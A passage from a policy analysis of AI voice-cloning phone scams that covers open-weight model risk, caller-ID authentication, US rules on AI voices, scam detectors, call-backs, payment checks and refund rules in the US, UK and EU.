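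A script for a fake bank call would probably fail all three conditions, because a hosted assistant can write it, a person can write it without AI, and so can many models that people have already downloaded. Voice cloning is more likely to meet the first condition because some hosts check consent. But several cloning models are already public, so a new one is less likely to meet the third condition unless it is much cheaper or works better in live calls.

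NTIA thought that open-weight models might contribute most to cyberattacks in the near term by helping with phishing and other forms of deception, and it mentioned voice cloning. But a presidential order had limited its report to models with at least 10 billion parameters, and many voice models, such as VibeVoice-1.5B, are far smaller. A size limit designed for powerful language models can therefore exclude the models that could imitate a victim's relative in a scam call.

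NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended collecting evidence, acting on specific risks and keeping the option of restricting some kinds of model later. It also acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive too late to apply one, because most research uses models that are already public.

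By 2026, Congress was more concerned with who made the models than with consumer fraud. None of the five main findings in the House report is about fraud against consumers. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative. The alternative might reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it would also give fraudsters another capable model to download. The report's concern about stripped safeguards therefore applies to American models too.

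Developers' tests before release include fraud, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Live, but they rarely estimate marginal risk, meaning how many more people would lose money if the developer published the model's weights. Instead, they measure whether a model refuses or how it behaves.

The study by Heiding and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, comes closer, because it compares the expected profit from scams using Meta's voice model with that from scams using its competitors' models. It found that fraudsters could expect to lose money using Meta's model and make money using ElevenLabs'. They would therefore have little reason to switch to Meta's, unless running it privately were much cheaper than the analysis assumed. Other developers could make the same comparison before a release, using current prices and the best tools available.

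### How to measure the effect

National fraud statistics cannot show how much one model contributed. For example, if fraudsters used a model for 5% of their calls and withholding it would prevent 15% of those, the total number of fraudulent calls would fall by less than 1%. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 67% in two years, so a change that small could not be distinguished from the effects of other causes.

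Recordings of scam calls would be more useful. Researchers could set up phone numbers that attract fraudsters, record the calls where the law allows it, and use software to estimate which calls contain synthetic speech and which model produced it. They would need to start before a major release and continue afterwards. If the new model's share of calls rose while the total stayed the same, fraudsters would mostly be switching from other tools. If the total also rose, but not in places where the model worked poorly in the local language, the release would probably have added fraud.

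Identifying the model would be difficult because phone lines degrade sound and fraudsters can alter it. The researchers could test their software on calls they made with known models, then publish its error rates. Even imperfect identification could reveal a large change.

Changes at hosted services could also provide evidence. Speechify switched off its weaker consent check for developers on 23 September 2026. If it shared information about blocked customers with its competitors, they could count how many of the same payment cards or voice samples appeared on their services in the following weeks. Matches would be evidence that customers had switched services. Customers who did not reappear might have given up, or they might have downloaded a model and used it where these services could not observe them.

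Interviews could help distinguish those two possibilities. Gressel and colleagues asked scam workers which tools they used, and future interviewers could also ask whether workers whose tool stopped working changed to another the same day, lost a week, or went back to doing the job by hand. Investigators could track the prices of criminal calling kits too. If prices rose and stayed high after a host closed its fraudulent accounts, the host would have removed something the sellers could not easily replace.

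## Which defences work whatever model the caller uses?

A fraudster who loses access to one voice model can switch to another or hire a person to make the calls. Either way, the scam succeeds only if the call reaches a phone, persuades the person who answers and leads to a payment. The phone company, the person who answers and the bank can each stop it without knowing what produced the voice, so the same defences also work against human callers.

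### Checking the number

Suppose the call to the retired teacher had displayed her bank's real phone number. Faking the displayed number is called spoofing, and US phone companies try to detect it with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, explains the steps:

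1. The phone company that puts the call on the network creates a short record with the caller's number, the company's own name and a rating of A, B or C.
2. It signs the record with a digital certificate, which only authorised phone companies can get, and sends the record along with the call.
3. The teacher's phone company uses a public key to check the record, and can then use the result to decide whether to block or label the call.

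The rating depends on what the first company knows about its customer. The company gives an A if it can identify the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number, a B if it can identify the customer but has not verified that right, and a C if it has no relationship with the caller, for example when it passes on a call from abroad.

Even a correct A rating does not show that the caller is honest. A fraudster can rent a number, phone the teacher from it and claim to be the bank, and the phone company would be right to give the call an A. At best, the system stops the fraudster from displaying the bank's number. In October 2025, the FCC acknowledged that people often don't know who is calling even when a call is authenticated, and proposed that phone companies also deliver verified caller names. That would help more, if someone checks the names properly.

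The system also has large gaps. It works only on networks that carry calls as internet traffic, and some phone companies still use older equipment. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls to hundreds of phone companies that use its products arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. TNS (2025), which also sells call protection, reported a higher share, 84%, for traffic between seven of the largest US providers in the first half of 2025.

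Many caller ID ratings are wrong. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the fake Biden calls in 2024, gave 3,978 of them an A based only on its customer's statement that it was entitled to the numbers. TNS told the FCC that some of the largest phone companies gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and that smaller ones gave an A to 57%.

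The ratings still contain some information. The table uses TransNexus' percentages to estimate what happens to 10,000 calls, leaving out those without a rating.

| Rating | Calls | Robocalls among them | Share that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |

A call rated C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as one rated A. But a phone company that blocked every C would stop 738 other calls along with the 62 robocalls, and 54 robocalls would still get through with an A. Some of the blocked callers would have no easy alternative. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC it feared its users' calls would receive a C and be blocked. Robocalls can be lawful, such as a clinic's reminders, so these figures do not measure fraud directly.

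### Cutting off the companies that carry the calls

Phone companies can also block calls based on where they come from. ZipDX, a company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the unlawful calls it had analysed. In principle, regulators could therefore remove much of the problem by acting against a few dozen of the 10,872 voice providers in the FCC's database.

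In practice, these companies often stay connected. They earn money from the calls they carry, and the FCC believes this discourages some of them from checking who sends the traffic. The body that oversees STIR/SHAKEN can withdraw a company's permission to sign calls. By May 2026, it had permanently withdrawn permission on its own initiative only when companies failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It had also withdrawn permission after some FCC enforcement actions.

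US phone companies must already know their customers and take reasonable steps against other companies that send them a high volume of illegal calls. In May 2026, the FCC proposed extending the duty to act against other companies to cover every illegal call. It also proposed specifying the checks this duty requires, which would include a real business address, the owners' identities and any recent investigations. These checks would begin at least 12 months after the FCC published a final rule, so they cannot be in force yet.

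The FCC has acted faster against particular companies. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The vote was partly a response to espionage. A fraudster who lost one source of numbers could also look for another.

It is hard to tell whether these measures have reduced fraud. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) estimates that robocalls that month were nearly 24% below the level of a year earlier, but up just under 2% over the first ten months of 2025. YouMail sells a robocall-blocking app, and its estimate includes lawful calls. A single well-prepared call to a company's finance department would also not noticeably change a total in the billions.

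### US law on AI voices

On 8 February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), telemarketers therefore need written consent before calling someone with such a voice, unless an exemption applies. This holds even if a live agent controls the voice. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the ruling limits AI calls but does not ban them, and the test is whether a real person is speaking in real time.

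Scammers will not ask for consent, so the ruling helps against them mainly by letting regulators and recipients act without proving fraud. They only have to show that the voice was artificial and that the caller had no consent. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per call, which matters to a marketing company with assets but much less to a criminal abroad nobody can identify.

The consent requirement was still in force in late 2026, but courts now have more freedom to interpret it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal district courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the law. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that AI callers still need consent. In February 2026, an appeals court rejected the FCC's written consent requirement for telemarketing robocalls and held that spoken consent was enough, as Womble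 Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026) explains. That ruling makes it easier for a company accused of calling without permission to claim it had consent, because it does not have to produce a signature.

The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC for an exception that would let political organisations use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The group says this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the exception could weaken a major deterrent. The FCC had not decided by 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

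Consent rules do not require AI callers to disclose that they are machines. The FCC (2024) proposed requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated, but the proposal is not binding. The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act do require some AI systems to disclose what they are. Disclosure helps people deal with honest companies, but it could also give fraudsters a small advantage, because people used to hearing disclosures may assume that a caller who makes none is human.

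### Screening calls and detecting scams

Recent iPhones and Google's Pixel phones can ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling before the owner picks up. This should stop a recording that cannot respond. But a conversational AI can answer as easily as a human fraudster, and the owner then has to judge the answer.

Software can also analyse the call itself, looking either for signs of synthetic speech or for the pattern of a scam. People are poor at recognising AI voices, so a reliable detector of synthetic speech would help. But it would also flag legitimate calls, such as a clinic's automated reminder or a call from someone who speaks through an assistive device, and it would miss a trafficked worker reading from a scam script. Such a detector is most useful when the recipient relies on the voice to identify the caller, as in a call from a supposed relative.

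Synthetic speech is also harder to recognise on a phone line, because the line removes some high and low frequencies and compresses the rest. In ASVspoof 2021, an international contest for detectors, the best entry still had an error rate of about 1.3% on speech sent through phone systems, when set to miss fakes at the same rate as it wrongly flagged real voices. The fakes came from speech generators that are now at least seven years old. Detectors have more difficulty with unfamiliar generators. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower than on older test sets, on a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Those clips came mostly from social media, so the figure does not apply directly to phone calls, but it shows how quickly good laboratory results can become out of date.

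A detector can look for the pattern of a scam in what the caller says, such as a claim to be an official followed by a question about savings, and a new voice model does not change that pattern. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a detector using transcripts, released by the Korean police, of 571 phone scams in which the callers posed as prosecutors. They fine-tuned small language models to decide whether a call was a scam, predict the caller's next line and explain its purpose. For comparison, they used conversations in which a real police officer summons someone.

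The best fine-tuned model, which has 10.8 billion parameters, was right 98% of the time, up from 71% before fine-tuning. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, was right 90% of the time. It missed almost no scams, but 10% of its answers were false alarms. If half the test calls were genuine, as in the full data set, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20% of the genuine calls and the fine-tuned model about 2%.

At the 2% rate, someone who received five calls a day would get a false warning about every ten days. The rate might be lower for ordinary calls, since few of them resemble a police summons, but a genuine call from a bank's fraud team could be as hard to classify. Kim and colleagues tested their detector only on written transcripts of one type of scam in one language. A phone would first have to transcribe live speech, and transcription mistakes could lower the accuracy. The detector might also do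 badly on a romance scam, which involves no official and no threat.

### Do warnings make people more suspicious?

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the predictions would help a person during a call. They divided 98 people into three groups and presented each group with 40 lines from a fake prosecutor, as audio and text. One group received no warning. Another received a single warning when the caller began asking about money. The third was shown, throughout the call, the AI's prediction of the caller's next line. Participants rated how suspicious they were at each of five stages, and the table shows the averages.

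| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | AI predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller describes a criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| The caller says the person may be involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| The caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| The caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

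The three groups differed significantly at the last two stages (p = 0.039 and p = 0.024), but neither result would pass a strict correction for testing five stages. At those two stages, the group with AI predictions was only 0.27 and 0.10 points more suspicious on average than the group with one warning, which is little support for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that continuous help works better than a single alert. Both groups were clearly more suspicious than the people who had no warning, so a simple alert at the right moment may provide most of the benefit.

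The paper reports no significant difference between one warning and none. That comparison may cover the whole call, including three stages before the warning appeared, when both groups had the same experience. At the final stage alone, the groups differed by 1.20 points, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

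The experiment has two larger limitations. Unlike real victims, participants were told beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, which raised suspicion in every group from the start. The researchers also measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have paid. Suspicious people can still comply. In the ViKing study, many volunteers said they had suspected a machine early on but gave up the information anyway.

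Fraudsters can also adapt to warnings. Kim and colleagues point out that a fake prosecutor could respond to an alert with legal threats or forged documents. Privacy is another problem, because the proposed app transcribes the conversation. It asks the phone's owner for permission and is meant to run on the phone itself, but the other person on the call has not agreed to the transcription.

### Hanging up and calling back

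The teacher could have ended the call and phoned the number printed on her bank card, and the bank would have told her it had not called. This works against a cloned voice, a stock voice or a human, because she chooses the number and no longer has to judge how the caller sounds. Similarly, a family can phone the relative directly or agree on a question that only they can answer.

The ViKing study offers some indirect evidence, because its AI caller usually gave up when a volunteer put it off. But the researchers had told it not to insist too much, and a real fraudster has good reason to keep the victim talking.

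That pressure is the main reason the habit fails. The caller may say that the money will be gone in minutes, that the investigation is secret, or that the son has lost his phone and is using a friend's. The habit also fails if people ring back the number that called them or one the caller dictates, because neither is independent. In South Korea, malicious phone apps have redirected calls to the fraudsters when victims tried to reach their banks. Calling from a second device would avoid this, but not everyone has one.

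Businesses can make call-backs compulsory, so that checking doesn't depend on an employee's willingness to question a caller. A call to a number already on file might have exposed the fraud behind the $108 million bank transfer. Such a rule slows every urgent payment, and it has to cover requests from senior people too, since fraudsters imitate them.

Banks also make genuine calls about suspicious payments. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says rule changes in force since 25 November make such fraud alerts easier to send. Quick alerts can stop a theft, but they also get customers used to the kind of call fraudsters imitate. A bank can reduce that risk if its alerts never ask for a code and always invite the customer to ring the number on the card.

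### Stopping the payment

The automated caller needed the teacher's code to enter her account. Her bank could have replaced the code with a passkey, a login credential that stays on her phone or computer and that she could not have read out, however convincing the voice was. This eliminates scam calls that ask for login codes, but customers who lose their device need another way to log in, and fraudsters will try to exploit it.

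A fraudster who cannot get into a customer's account has to persuade the customer to send the money. The bank can compare that payment with the customer's usual behaviour, check whether the payee's name matches the receiving account, and ask what the payment is for. It can also delay the payment, which gives a frightened customer time to calm down and talk to someone else. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed payment firms to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

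A bank check that misses most fraudulent payments could still make automated scam calls unprofitable. In estimates derived from Heiding and colleagues' study, the most profitable voice system stopped making money if its success rate fell by 23%. A bank that blocked one in four of the fraudulent payments would have about the same effect, and the fraudster could not avoid the check by switching models. The estimate assumes running costs of $10 an hour, so the bank would have to block a larger share of payments if the software cost less to run.

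These checks fail if the fraudster coaches the customer to lie about the payment's purpose. They also depend on the bank acting on signs of distress, which the AI bank officers tested by Bartelds and colleagues usually failed to do. A three-day delay does little against a romance scam in which the victim has trusted the scammer for months. None of these checks apply once someone has withdrawn cash and put it into a bitcoin machine.

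False alarms cause problems for honest customers. A delayed payment can hold up a house purchase or an urgent repair. Banks may question older people more often because fraudsters target them, and customers who do not speak the bank's language may have more trouble explaining that a payment is genuine.

### Recovering the money, and who pays if it is gone

Banks can recover more stolen money when they act quickly, because fraudsters move it through several accounts or turn it into cryptocurrency. The FBI's complaint centre has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2023, the team acted on 3,008 cases involving $758 million, and the banks froze $538 million, or 71%. The frozen money equalled about 4% of the $12.5 billion in losses reported to the centre that year. Most victims complain too late or have paid in a way that banks cannot reverse.

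The UK has shifted much of the remaining loss to payment firms. Since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse most customers who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, whether the caller was a person or a program. The limit was £85,000 per claim when the rule began, and the firm may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

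The regulator's early figures showed that victims got back nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in the cases covered. This is good evidence that the rule compensates people, but not that it prevents fraud. The rule reduces fraud only if it leads firms to stop more scam payments, and it may also lead them to refuse or delay honest ones. It does not cover cash, card payments, transfers abroad or cryptocurrency. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose their claim, unless they were vulnerable.

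Phone companies and social media platforms pay nothing under the UK rule, although many scams reach victims through them. Other governments are spreading the responsibility more widely. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows the government to require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that payment firms should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and that platforms that ignored a warning about fraudulent content should compensate those firms. Under the agreement, these duties would apply only after a transition period.

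In the United States, a victim's right to a refund depends largely on who made the transfer. If the fraudster used the teacher's code to move her money, federal law generally treats the transfer as unauthorised, and her bank must refund most or all of it if she reports it promptly. If the caller persuaded her to send the money herself, she generally has no federal right to a refund.
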